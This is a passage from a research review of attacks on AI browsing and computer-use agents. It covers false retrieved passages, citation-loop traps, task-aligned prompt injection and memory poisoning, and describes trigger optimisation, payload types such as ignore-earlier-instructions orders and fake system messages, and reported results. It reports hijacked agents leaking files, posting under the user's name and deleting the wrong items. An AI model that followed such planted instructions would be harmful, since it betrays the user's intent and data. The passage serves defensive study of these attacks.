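To test the effect of false information, the researchers had agents judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages, and replaced one, three or five of the passages with false ones. They measured the drift rate, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out cases where the agent said it couldn't tell. Across five models from 2024, the drift rate was 7.9% with clean passages, 40.2% with one false passage and 55.8% with three. It hardly changed with five. An attacker therefore doesn't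 need to control most of what an agent reads.

False passages written in the plain style of a news agency misled the agents most, with a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal academic style full of citations and 36.9% for rumour.

Zhan and colleagues also compared confident and cautious versions of the same claims. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording, such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of those with confident wording. If this holds up, an attacker could discredit a true statement by making it sound tentative. However, the rates for individual models move in steps of about seven percentage points, which implies a small sample of around 15 claims in each condition.

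The loops consisted of fake papers inserted into a real network of scientific citations. The papers cited one another in a circle, so an agent that followed the references came back to where it started. The agent could use up its ten permitted tool calls this way even if it rejected everything in the papers. GPT-4o entered the loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%.

Llama 3 seemed to do best, at 5.6%, but it looked up a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. In the benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, the same problem made Llama 4 Maverick look safer than it was.

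Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With half of the passages false, average drift fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The newer models entered traps in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older models other than Llama 3. But they escaped sooner, spending 36% of their steps among fake papers in loops of the same length, compared with about 54% for those four older models.

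The researchers conclude that resisting false information and avoiding loops are independent abilities. Their best evidence is that a statistical model trained to predict one kind of failure was barely better than guessing at predicting the other. The newer agents' scores fit this conclusion less well, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest failure rates on both tests. It is safer to conclude only that doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had the lowest drift, at 26.3%, but still entered 58% of the traps.

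Classifying attacks by target puts both false passages and loops under reasoning, but they need different defenses. Checking sources would help against false passages, while a limit on repeated visits could stop a loop without checking any facts. Such a limit might also have stopped the agent in Mind the Web that kept reloading a page.

### Instructions that redirect the task

In an attack on control, the attacker instructs the agent to do something the user never asked for. In the crude version, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Shapira and colleagues used what they call task-aligned injection, which presents the attacker's instruction as a way to do the user's task better. The attacker might write a comment saying that the page is out of date and a newer version is available elsewhere.

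Researchers built a travel site called City-Explorer, posted malicious comments on it, and asked four agents to summarise or analyse the pages. The agents were OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator, running on models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, Do Browser joined the attacker's video meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, and its stated reason was to get a better summary. In another, it posted a false confession of theft to the user's Twitter account. Browser Use opened a system file on the user's computer and sent its contents to the attacker's server.

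The researchers describe nine types of harmful outcome and report success rates of 80% to 100%. They measured these rates on a site they built, using open-ended tasks that leave the agent to plan its own steps, so the rates don't show how often such comments would work on other sites or tasks.

The harm an attacker could do depended heavily on where the agent ran. Do Browser is an extension in the user's browser, so it has the user's logins and saved passwords. Browser Use starts a fresh browser without those logins, but it runs on the user's computer and can reach local files. OpenOperator runs on a remote machine without access to the user's logins or local files. Some attacks don't need such access, and an attacker could make any of the agents stop its task early, follow a link to the wrong site or give the user a false summary.

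The wording of the user's request also mattered. Operator normally asked for confirmation before posting anything, but when the user said they would be away and told it to handle the job "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name without asking. In an August 2026 demonstration by the security firm Zenity, a newsletter sign-up page similarly led Atlas to message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. The demonstration shows that a complete attack on a commercial product was possible, but it gives no success rate.

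TRAP, a benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, examines which features make an instruction work. It adapts 18 ordinary tasks from an existing test environment called REAL, using its copies of six popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. It combines seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with five known methods of manipulating language models, and tests each task with all 35 combinations. Across six models from 2025, the agents clicked the planted button or link in 25% of runs.

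Small changes had large effects on how often attacks succeeded. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links. Mentioning a detail of the user's task, such as calling the content "event details" when the user had asked about an event, raised success by up to nearly six times. This fits the AgentBait results, where a harmful step worked better when it seemed to belong to the task.

Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant. An attacker who doesn't know which model a user's agent runs on could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant one and expect it to work on most others.

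The click rate leaves out some of the damage. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent read the planted text and then ran out of steps, so the user got no result even if the agent never clicked.

TRAP also shows that attacks on reasoning are hard to separate from attacks on control. Every injection contains an instruction to click, but the choice of persuasive argument affects whether the agent obeys. To address both parts of such an attack, a defense would need to search for commands and check the page's claims.

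### Diverted agents and completed attacks

A hijacked agent may fail to finish what the attacker wants. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured this by scoring each attack twice. It used copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and of a forum like Reddit, where the attacker could only post as an ordinary user. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, making the attacker an owner of it and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining these goals with two simple user tasks per site and two ways of delivering the attacker's instruction gave 84 cases. In the main results, the attacker knew what the user had asked for.

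The first score records whether the agent ever worked on something other than the user's task. GPT-4o judged this from the agent's reasoning and actions. The second records whether the attacker's goal was complete at the end. Fixed rules applied to the state of the site determined this. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model and set-up | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
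|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree, with a warning about page instructions | 17% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, accessibility tree, trained to rank sources of instructions | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| o1, accessibility tree, trained to rank sources of instructions | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58% | 6% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 54% | 4% | 61% |

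A manual review of one set of attacks found that GPT-4o took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half of them. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task. Often it clicked on unrelated things, even while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.

Planted text diverted GPT-4o mini in more than half of the cases, but reporting only completed attacks would make it look perfectly safe. Reporting only diversions would overstate the harm, since an agent that opens a settings page and gets stuck hasn't deleted anything. The two scores also point to different remedies. A high diversion rate means that the model accepts instructions from the wrong source, while a low completion rate may mean only that the model is bad at carrying out tasks, as GPT-4o mini was with the user's own tasks.

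Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The protection should weaken as models improve, unless they also become harder to divert. The table gives some support for this, because o1 was diverted most often and also completed the most attacks. But o1 is only one model, and the software around it differed from that used with GPT-4o and Claude.

The number of steps also matters. TRAP needs one click, and LoginTrap needs the agent to log in, a routine task on a page built to make it easy. Many of WASP's goals require finding the right settings page and filling in several fields correctly. LoginTrap's 86% completion rate shows that a low rate isn't a general property of browsing agents, but newer agents might not complete 86% of WASP's attacks, given the extra steps.

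Results from 2026 models also show that an agent can complete the user's task while carrying out an attacker's instructions. *SIR* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, ran 50 cases with planted instructions on each of three models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the user's task in 94% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 98%. In most of the runs where the attacker succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task. The study scored only the end result, so an agent may have warned the user along the way. Without a warning, a user who saw the finished task would have no reason to suspect that the agent had done anything else.

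## Classifying attacks by how long the corruption lasts

A payload stored in an agent's persistent memory remains there after the session ends. Some researchers think this persistence matters more than which part of the agent an attack corrupts. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, states that "the defining risk is temporal". Conference slides from OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, describe memory corruption as using the same techniques as prompt injection, but over a longer timescale and with different consequences.

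### Four levels of duration

The corruption can last for:

1. **One response.** The payload changes a single answer or action, as when hidden text made a model write one summary in pirate talk.
2. **One session.** The payload stays in the working context and can affect every later step of the same task.
3. **Later sessions of one user.** The agent stores the payload in persistent memory and reads it back during other tasks.
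4. **Other users or agents.** Several people or agents read from the same store, so a page that one of them visits can affect the rest. *PerMIT* notes that shared memory can contaminate other users even when nobody is attacking.

*From Thinker to Society* divides memory more simply, into short-term and long-term. Some assistants fall between the second and third levels because they keep one conversation open while the user makes several separate requests.

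How long the corruption lasts does not determine how soon it does harm. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of assistants that store facts about their users, describes planted memories that can lie dormant and then resurface in several later conversations. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), by contrast, poisoned memories changed an agent's behaviour without a trigger. Both attacks belong to the third level, but a user would probably notice them at different times.

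### The argument for putting duration first

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for treating lasting attacks separately. First, the request that sets off the attack may have nothing to do with the one that brought in the payload, so the user has no reason to expect trouble. Second, the later request may not involve a malicious page. A defence that inspects only what the agent receives during that request may miss the attack, and an investigator will find it hard to trace the harm to its source.

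A lasting attack can also cause harm more than once. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the claim as a preference and forward every future invoice, long after the email has left its context.

A longer-lasting attack isn't necessarily more severe. A false preference for one brand of coffee could stay in an agent's memory for a year and do the user very little harm, while an attack that lasts only one session can expose a password.

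### How a payload reaches a later session

Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism with a sequence of sessions, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \ldots, \tau_T$, each covering one task. $M_t$ is the content of the agent's memory after session $t$, and $M_0$ is empty. Two operations connect the sessions:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the search that runs before session $t$, $x_t$ is the user's request, and $c_t$ is what the search adds to that request. $U$ is the memory update after the session.

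The attacker's text enters once, in something the agent reads during session $t_0$, and the attacker does nothing more. Every session starts with a fresh context, so the payload can affect a later session only through memory. Four things must then happen:

- The update after session $t_0$ writes the payload, or at least its meaning, into memory.
- The payload survives later updates.
- The search retrieves it for some later request.
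- The model acts on it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of writing the payload is 0.5 and the chance that it survives is 0.8. In each later task, the chance of retrieving it is 0.3, and the chance that the model acts on it once retrieved is 0.25. For a single later task, the attack succeeds with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.03$$

or 3%. Over twenty later tasks, the chance of at least one success is

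$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.25)^{20}\right] \approx 0.32$$

or about 32%. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that a payload which survives at all lasts through all twenty. Writing and survival each happen once, so they limit the total to 40% however many tasks follow. Retrieval and action get a new chance with every task.

Over many later tasks, reducing the chance of writing therefore matters more than reducing the chance of retrieval. For one later task, halving either chance has the same effect. Over twenty tasks, halving the chance of writing lowers the total to 16%, while halving the chance of retrieval lowers it only to 21%.

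### Where real attacks fail

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, MemoryDojo, to measure these steps separately. It contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, and the agents use office, travel, banking and messaging tools instead of a browser. In the main test, the researchers added an instruction to the output of one tool in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to transfer $10 to an outside account and to recommend a particular hotel.

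The test used five open-source memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. The table gives results for the 93 sequences whose tasks all came from one area, such as banking.

| Memory system | Payload stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those in which the attack succeeded | Later tasks with a successful attack | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
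| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

Mem0 and Graphiti had similarly low success rates per task, but for different reasons. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, and the extracted facts often omitted the payload. Graphiti almost always stored the payload, but its search returns only short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the payload was in the full record but not in the statements the search returned.

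The attack usually failed even when the system retrieved the payload. With four of the systems, it succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks where the payload reached the model, and with Mem0 it succeeded in a smaller share.

The Letta results also show the limits of the independence assumption. The attack succeeded in 15% of later tasks, but those successes came from only 17% of the sequences. If the tasks were independent, the same number of successes would have been spread across many more sequences. In sequences where the attack worked at all, it seems to have worked in nearly every later task, probably because Letta adds a block of core memory to every request.

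Another set of sequences was closer to the illustrative example. These sequences averaged about 21 later tasks, and the agent's memory held around 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 4.7% of later tasks, but 31% of runs had at least one later task in which it succeeded.

Yang and colleagues then had another model rewrite the payloads to suit each memory system, using feedback from practice runs. With Letta, the share of retrievals that led to a successful attack rose from 24% to 64%.

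The Graphiti results are stronger evidence for classifying attacks by duration. The rewritten payloads succeeded in 4% of the sessions that planted them, down from 23%, but the share of sequences in which the attack succeeded in a later session rose from 25% to 30%. Measuring only the first session would have made the rewritten attack look much weaker than the original.

### How long poisoned memory keeps working

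A payload can outlast the entry that first contained it. When an agent retrieves an instruction and follows it, the memory system may store a record of that session that includes the instruction. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and distinguish it from persistence, where a later task retrieves the original entry. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved a payload retrieved at least one entry produced by propagation. Deleting the original entry might therefore leave the attack in place.

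One experiment tested whether the effect fades by comparing the first ten tasks after the attack with tasks more than thirty sessions later, in sequences that mixed all four areas of work. The attack's success rate fell in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15%, and retrieval stayed above 50%.

However, Letta's result depended on its memory being empty at the start. When memory already held the 50 or so ordinary conversations, Letta retrieved the payload in only 8% of later tasks, and the attack never succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected which new information Letta moved into its core block. For A-MEM and Memora, the same conversations lowered the payload's retrieval rate by more than 30 percentage points but didn't stop the attack. An agent that someone has used for months may be harder to poison than a new one,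 at least with a single payload.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with three models. The agents received quiz questions as plain text, images or PDFs, each containing an instruction to remember a rule. One rule was to invite an outsider to every calendar event the user created.

OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions, OpenClaw leaked private information in 55.5% of trials and Claude Code in 81.7%. Claude Code leaked information more often than it stored the rule, so the new-session trials apparently began with the rule already in memory. If so, an attack that had to both store the rule and leak information would succeed about 41% of the time against OpenClaw and 55% against Claude Code.

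The researchers also retested the stored rules after one, three and five harmless question-answering tasks, using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results varied widely:

| Scenario and agent | No tasks in between | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, Claude Code | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Calendar, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Email, Claude Code | 93.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
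| Email, OpenClaw | 36.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Shared document, Claude Code | 83.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Shared document, OpenClaw | 73.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Form, Claude Code | 86.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Form, OpenClaw | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

All eight rates are lower after five tasks than at the start, and their average falls from 80% to 67%. Several rise between one test and the next, and Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no general steady decay. The individual changes are often only one or two trials out of what appear to be 30, so any one of them could be chance, but a fall in all eight is harder to explain by chance. The results fit a slow and uneven decline, though five tasks are too few to show where it would end.

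### Conversation history, memory and skills

How long an attack lasts also depends on what the agent uses to carry information forward. Li and colleagues compared three options: the history of an open conversation, which the agent still has when the user makes a new request; a memory that the agent writes to and searches; and a library of skills, which are stored procedures that the agent reuses for certain kinds of task.

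The researchers call the shared pattern a sleeper attack, in which content planted during one request does its harm during a later, innocent one. Their benchmark has 1,896 test cases, in which a language model simulates the outputs of the agent's tools. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, they also tested attacks that had to succeed within a single request. The table shows average success rates.

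| What the attacker plants | Within one request | Through conversation history | Through memory | Through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction for later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details, then use them | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

In one case of the second kind, the user was looking for a coffee shop. The agent asked for a private code repository's ID and a collaborator's name, added the collaborator to the repository, and then returned the coffee shop results.

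False information worked best overall, partly because the agent only had to do what the user requested. In one example, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted a different product because the ID on record came from the attacker. The same model had asked for confirmation before a deletion when the attack took place within one request.

Each combination of attack and storage type had its own template for the planted text, so some of the differences between storage types may come from the wording. The ranking of storage types also varies by model. On GPT-5.4, instructions planted in conversation history never worked, but those planted in memory or skills worked about 35% of the time.

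The differences between storage types grew as the researchers added harmless requests between planting and trigger. When the trigger came at the twentieth request instead of the second, the success rate of false-information attacks fell from 62.7% to 40.7% through conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills. Later messages draw the agent's attention away from older ones, but the agent consults a skill whenever a suitable task comes up.

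Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, an existing agent program, with working file, database and web tools. They added the payload to a page the agent had retrieved. The attack succeeded in about 40% of 150 cases with each of two models, so the effect doesn't depend on simulated tools. The tasks were still synthetic, and a cooperative simulated user supplied any details the agent asked for.

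### Attacks that a short test misses

A failed attack can succeed later if the payload is still in memory. When an agent had stored the payload but not carried out the attack, Li and colleagues gave it one more triggering request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus with instructions in memory, this raised the share of stored payloads that had worked from 41.0% to 85.6%. When the same kind of payload came through skills, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

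Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between sessions. When Claude Code ran on the model Qwen3-Max, the payload caused a leak in 6.4% of the sessions that planted it and in 70.0% of later trials. The planting session contained only a quiz question, while the stored rules applied to tasks such as creating calendar events, so a low leak rate in that session is a poor measure of the danger.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* is an account of related research by a scientist who worked with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attacks of several steps each and sorted them into four types:

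- chain poisoning
- policy rewriting
- backdoor triggering, in which a stored payload waits for a particular cue
- slow drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes gradually

Evaluations that looked at one step at a time could miss the backdoor and slow-drift attacks until the effects appeared in later interactions. This is evidence of when the harm becomes visible, but not of how long a payload survives in memory. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the study appeared in IEEE Access and cautions that simulated attacks cannot show how common real ones are.

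### Duration and target are separate

A stored payload does no harm until it changes what an agent believes or does, so most attacks on memory have a second target.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, studied stored text that controls which tools an agent uses later. They gave agents pairs of tools for the same job, one safe and one risky, and by default told the agents to prefer the safe one. The attacker used an ordinary conversation to get the agent to store a preference for the risky tool. The researchers then cleared the conversation, so that only memory could carry the attacker's influence, and gave the agent an innocent task.

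Each test ran under three conditions: with nothing added to memory, with a harmless memory and with the malicious one. The agents never misused tools in the first two conditions. With the malicious memory, they chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials, across three models from 2025 and two common software frameworks. The harmless-memory condition rules out the explanation that retrieving any memory confuses the agent.

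In a second test, the malicious memory changed the order of the agent's actions, for example by making it transfer money before a required audit. The attack worked in 53% to 69% of trials. It harms the user without using a forbidden tool, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't prevent it.

The attack on tool choice was also durable. In the main persistence test, it still worked in every trial after more than 30 rounds. After 100 harmless records were added to memory, it still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. When the software summarised conversations before storing them, the agents stored the preference only 61% to 64% of the time, but the attack worked whenever they did.

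These rates are far higher than the 14% to 24% that Yang and colleagues found for payloads that agents had retrieved. Xu and colleagues chose tasks to which the stored preference applied directly, and their standard instructions told the agent to put stored preferences ahead of its default guidelines. Removing that instruction lowered the rate only to 94% for two of the models, so the choice of tasks may explain more of the difference than the instruction does. The experiment is good evidence that stored text can control an agent's actions, but it doesn't show how easily a web page could plant that text, because the attacker could talk to the agent directly.

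Xu and colleagues' attack places its payload in memory but changes the agent's actions, so it can be classified as an attack on either. The grid below separates where the payload sits from what it changes by combining Franklin and colleagues' targets with the four levels of duration, a combination that none of these studies uses. Memory has no row because it is what makes an attack on one of the other targets last.

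| Target | One response | One session | Later sessions of one user | Other users or agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Hidden text changes the summary of one page | A label that only the agent receives stays in the context and affects later steps | The agent stores the page word for word, and the label returns during another task | Several agents retrieve the stored page from a shared memory |
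| Reasoning | A biased product page changes one recommendation | A circle of fake papers uses up the agent's permitted steps | A false product ID leads the agent to delete the wrong item | A false statement in a company wiki misleads every agent that searches it |
| Action | The agent clicks a planted button | The agent leaves its task to change the user's account settings | A stored rule adds an outsider to new calendar events | Agents that share a library of skills all follow a poisoned one |

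The last column lists possible cases. The experiments by Yang, Li, Huang and their colleagues each involved only one user's agent, so their rates don't measure how often an attack would spread through a shared store.

How long the corruption lasts depends on the victim's agent as well as on the attack, because the agent's own software stores the payload. The same hidden instruction lasts for one session in an agent without persistent memory and may last for dozens in an agent that uses Letta to keep memory between sessions. A company that knows how its own agent stores and retrieves information can estimate how long a payload would last there, but the malicious page alone isn't enough to make that estimate.

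## How a web page poisons an agent's memory

A seller can use a product description to poison the memory of a shopper's agent only if the agent reads the description, saves it and retrieves it during a later task. The seller can't access the memory directly. Early research on memory attacks avoided this difficulty by giving the attacker more access.

### Attacks that need more than a web page

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could add records to the agent's memory or document collection. Each record paired a request with a response. When a new request arrived, the agent retrieved the records with the most similar requests and used them as examples. The attacker's records contained a trigger phrase and a harmful response, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The attack worked only if the user's request also contained the trigger phrase.

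An automatic search chose the phrase. The agent's software converts each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. The search looked for a trigger $x$ with the lowest value of

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x) + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)$$

The first term falls as requests containing the trigger move away from ordinary requests, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, falls as the triggered requests move closer to one another. The trigger also had to read naturally and make the model produce the harmful response. Requests with the trigger formed their own cluster, where the nearest records were the attacker's, while ordinary requests still retrieved ordinary records.

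In tests on agents for driving, question answering and health records, the agents retrieved the attacker's records 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its final goal 63% of the time. Fewer than 0.1% of the stored records were malicious. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%, which is closer to the 82% for retrieval than to the 63% for the final goal.

Chen and colleagues point out that some agents search unverified sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. An attacker could get a malicious record into the collection that way, but would still need the user to type the trigger.

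*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks the agent questions, and the agent saves its own answers as examples for later. Whenever a later user mentions a targeted item, such as one patient's records, the attack makes the agent use a different item, such as another patient's records.

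The attacker starts with a normal question and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use the second patient's data. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the software saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent has its earlier reasoning as an example, so it needs less prompting to make the same swap. After four or five rounds of shortening, the saved question looks ordinary, but the saved reasoning still contains the swap. If a victim asks something similar, the agent will probably retrieve the saved exchange.

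One of the agents shopped on a simulated site with 1.18 million real products, and the attacker tried to switch customers from one item to another. The attack succeeded in 77.4% of tests with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. Adding ordinary records to memory made little difference to the GPT-4o shopping agent, but in one set of medical tests it cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%.

MINJA depends on the attacker and victim sharing a memory. Zou and colleagues consider this unrealistic because each user normally has a separate one. Dong and colleagues reply that many agent frameworks pool users' records, and that where memories are separate, an attacker could take over the victim's account. But an attacker who controls the account has little need for MINJA.

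### Changing an agent's plan

Some web agents keep a written plan outside the model, so an attacker who can edit the plan can redirect the agent. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues call this plan injection in *Context manipulation attacks* (2025). They tested it on Agent-E, which uses one model to divide the user's request into steps and another to carry them out in the browser. After each step, the planning model checks progress against the plan and adjusts it if necessary. The researchers added false steps directly to the plan.

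False steps unrelated to the user's request often failed. None of the unrelated steps that told the agent to send out private data worked, because the planning model checked them against the request. Connecting the false step to the user's task raised the success rate for stealing data to 35.6%, and adding plausible steps in between raised it to 53.3%. In a recipe search, the agent might look for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker.

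The success rate also depended on the type of question. False steps related to the task changed the agent's stated opinion in 94.7% of runs but led it to give a wrong factual answer in only 18.7%.

The researchers also compared plan injection with instructions on web pages, using 45 tasks in which the attacker wanted the user's private data. They tested a second agent, Browser-use, which has no separate planner, so they added false entries to its memory instead. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. They then marked web content as data and added safety rules to the agents' standing instructions. Attacks through web pages became much less effective, but the best plan injections still worked in 46% of runs on Agent-E, and the best false memories worked in 63% on Browser-use.

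The researchers put their text in the plan and the memory, outside the markers that surrounded web content. The result shows that protecting one input leaves the others exposed, not that attacks on memory are inherently stronger.

Patlan and colleagues describe their attacker as having minimal access because it can't change the user's request, the pages or the agent's code. A seller, by contrast, can change a page but can't normally edit a file on the user's computer. The researchers suggest that an attacker could reach the plan through a malicious browser extension, an insecure local file or an outside storage company. They cite a DeepSeek database that was publicly accessible in January 2025 and exposed users' chats, but don't report that anyone altered them.

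Agent-E also makes a new plan for each session. Plan injection therefore counts as an attack on memory when classified by what it corrupts, but as a one-session attack when classified by how long the corruption lasts.

### From a product page to another site

Zou and colleagues limited the attacker to posting text on a website. Their attack, eTAMP, begins when a user asks an agent to buy an Xbox controller skin. It then has four steps:

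1. The agent opens a malicious seller's product page. The page contains an instruction that applies only when the agent is on Reddit, so the agent ignores it and continues shopping.
2. The software saves the whole trajectory, including the text of the product page.
3. Days later, the user asks the agent to find good games on Reddit. The software retrieves the shopping trajectory because both tasks concern gaming.
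4. The agent is now on Reddit, so the instruction applies. The agent opens an address that posts a five-star review of the seller's product.

The delay helps hide the attack. In the four models the researchers checked, the payload took effect during the first task in at most 0.7% of runs, and usually in none.

The experiments used copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. The researchers matched products and posts from one site with later tasks on another, creating about 280 pairs of tasks. They tried three kinds of payload on six models. One was a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, another imitated an urgent system message, and the third applied only if the agent was having trouble with the site.

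To create that trouble, they made the browser ignore 40% of clicks, scroll in the wrong direction and scramble everything the agent typed. The table shows how often the agents completed ordinary tasks when not under attack, then how often each attack succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct order | Fake system message | "If in trouble", normal browser | "If in trouble", unreliable browser |
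|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.6% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The payload tested by Zou and colleagues told the agent to act only if it was struggling. In a normal browser, an agent that read the instruction and was willing to follow it would often have had no reason to act. Zou and colleagues conclude that agents become much easier to manipulate when they are struggling, which they call frustration exploitation, but the attack may have succeeded more often mainly because its condition was met more often.

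The agents with the unreliable browser also had up to 37 steps instead of 15, and an attack counted as successful if the agent opened the attacker's address at any step. GPT-5-mini's average number of steps slightly more than doubled, from 7.7 to 17.7, but the success rate rose ninefold, so the extra steps alone probably don't explain the increase. The researchers tested only the third payload with the unreliable browser. Testing the direct order there too would have helped to separate these explanations.

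GPT-5.2 was vulnerable even when the browser worked normally. In that condition, the fake system message worked on it 22.3% of the time, almost as often as the third payload did when the browser was failing.

The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal, but the effect differed between models. With the unreliable browser, GPT-5-mini posted the promotional review in 53.4% of cases where that was the goal, but opened the classified-ads purchase address in only 13.1%. GPT-5.2 posted the review in 9.5% of cases and opened the address in 32.1%.

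Some models might have resisted the attack only because they missed the fake system message in a long history. To check this, the researchers asked five models to find the message in the stored text. GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models tested found it at least 98.9% of the time, so failing to notice it probably doesn't explain why attacks rarely succeeded on the Qwen models. GPT-OSS-120B found it only 6.7% of the time, yet the same message had worked on that model in 14.5% of attacks. The test therefore seems to underestimate how well GPT-OSS-120B can find the message, perhaps because the model sometimes returned empty answers.

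### Limits of the eTAMP experiments

For their main results, Zou and colleagues placed constructed trajectories directly in the context of the later task, without running the search that would normally choose which memories to retrieve. They matched the tasks by similarity to make retrieval plausible, but an agent with months of records might retrieve something else. If it retrieved the poisoned record only half the time, the attack's success rates would fall by about half.

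Even without an attack, no agent completed more than 17% of its tasks. With the unreliable browser, GPT-5.2 opened the attacker's address more often than it completed the user's task. The attack needed only one command, with the address already supplied, while the user's task could take many steps.

The researchers argue that eTAMP could get round a rule that limits an agent to the sites it needs for its current task. Such a rule might block Reddit while the agent is shopping, but the payload takes effect only later, when the user has sent the agent to Reddit and the rule allows access. This is plausible, but the researchers never tested the attack against such a rule. A requirement that the user approve every post and purchase would still apply during the later task, wherever the instruction came from.

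They didn't test any other established defence either. They did try repeating the user's request at every step to keep GPT-5.2 on task, but this didn't help. The fake system message succeeded 25.2% of the time with the reminder, compared with 22.3% without it.

### False memories in assistants that save facts

An assistant with consolidated memory saves facts from a page rather than the whole page, so the attacker has to get something harmful into those facts. The original wording may not matter. When Yang and colleagues checked whether a payload had reached memory, they counted rewritten versions that kept its meaning and fragments that kept only part of it.

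*Hidden in Memory* tested this with six models from 2026. The user gave the assistant a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, to which the attacker had added text designed to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Some false memories were about opinions and preferences, such as a favourite brand of drink. Others were about actions, such as always uploading exported files to a particular address.

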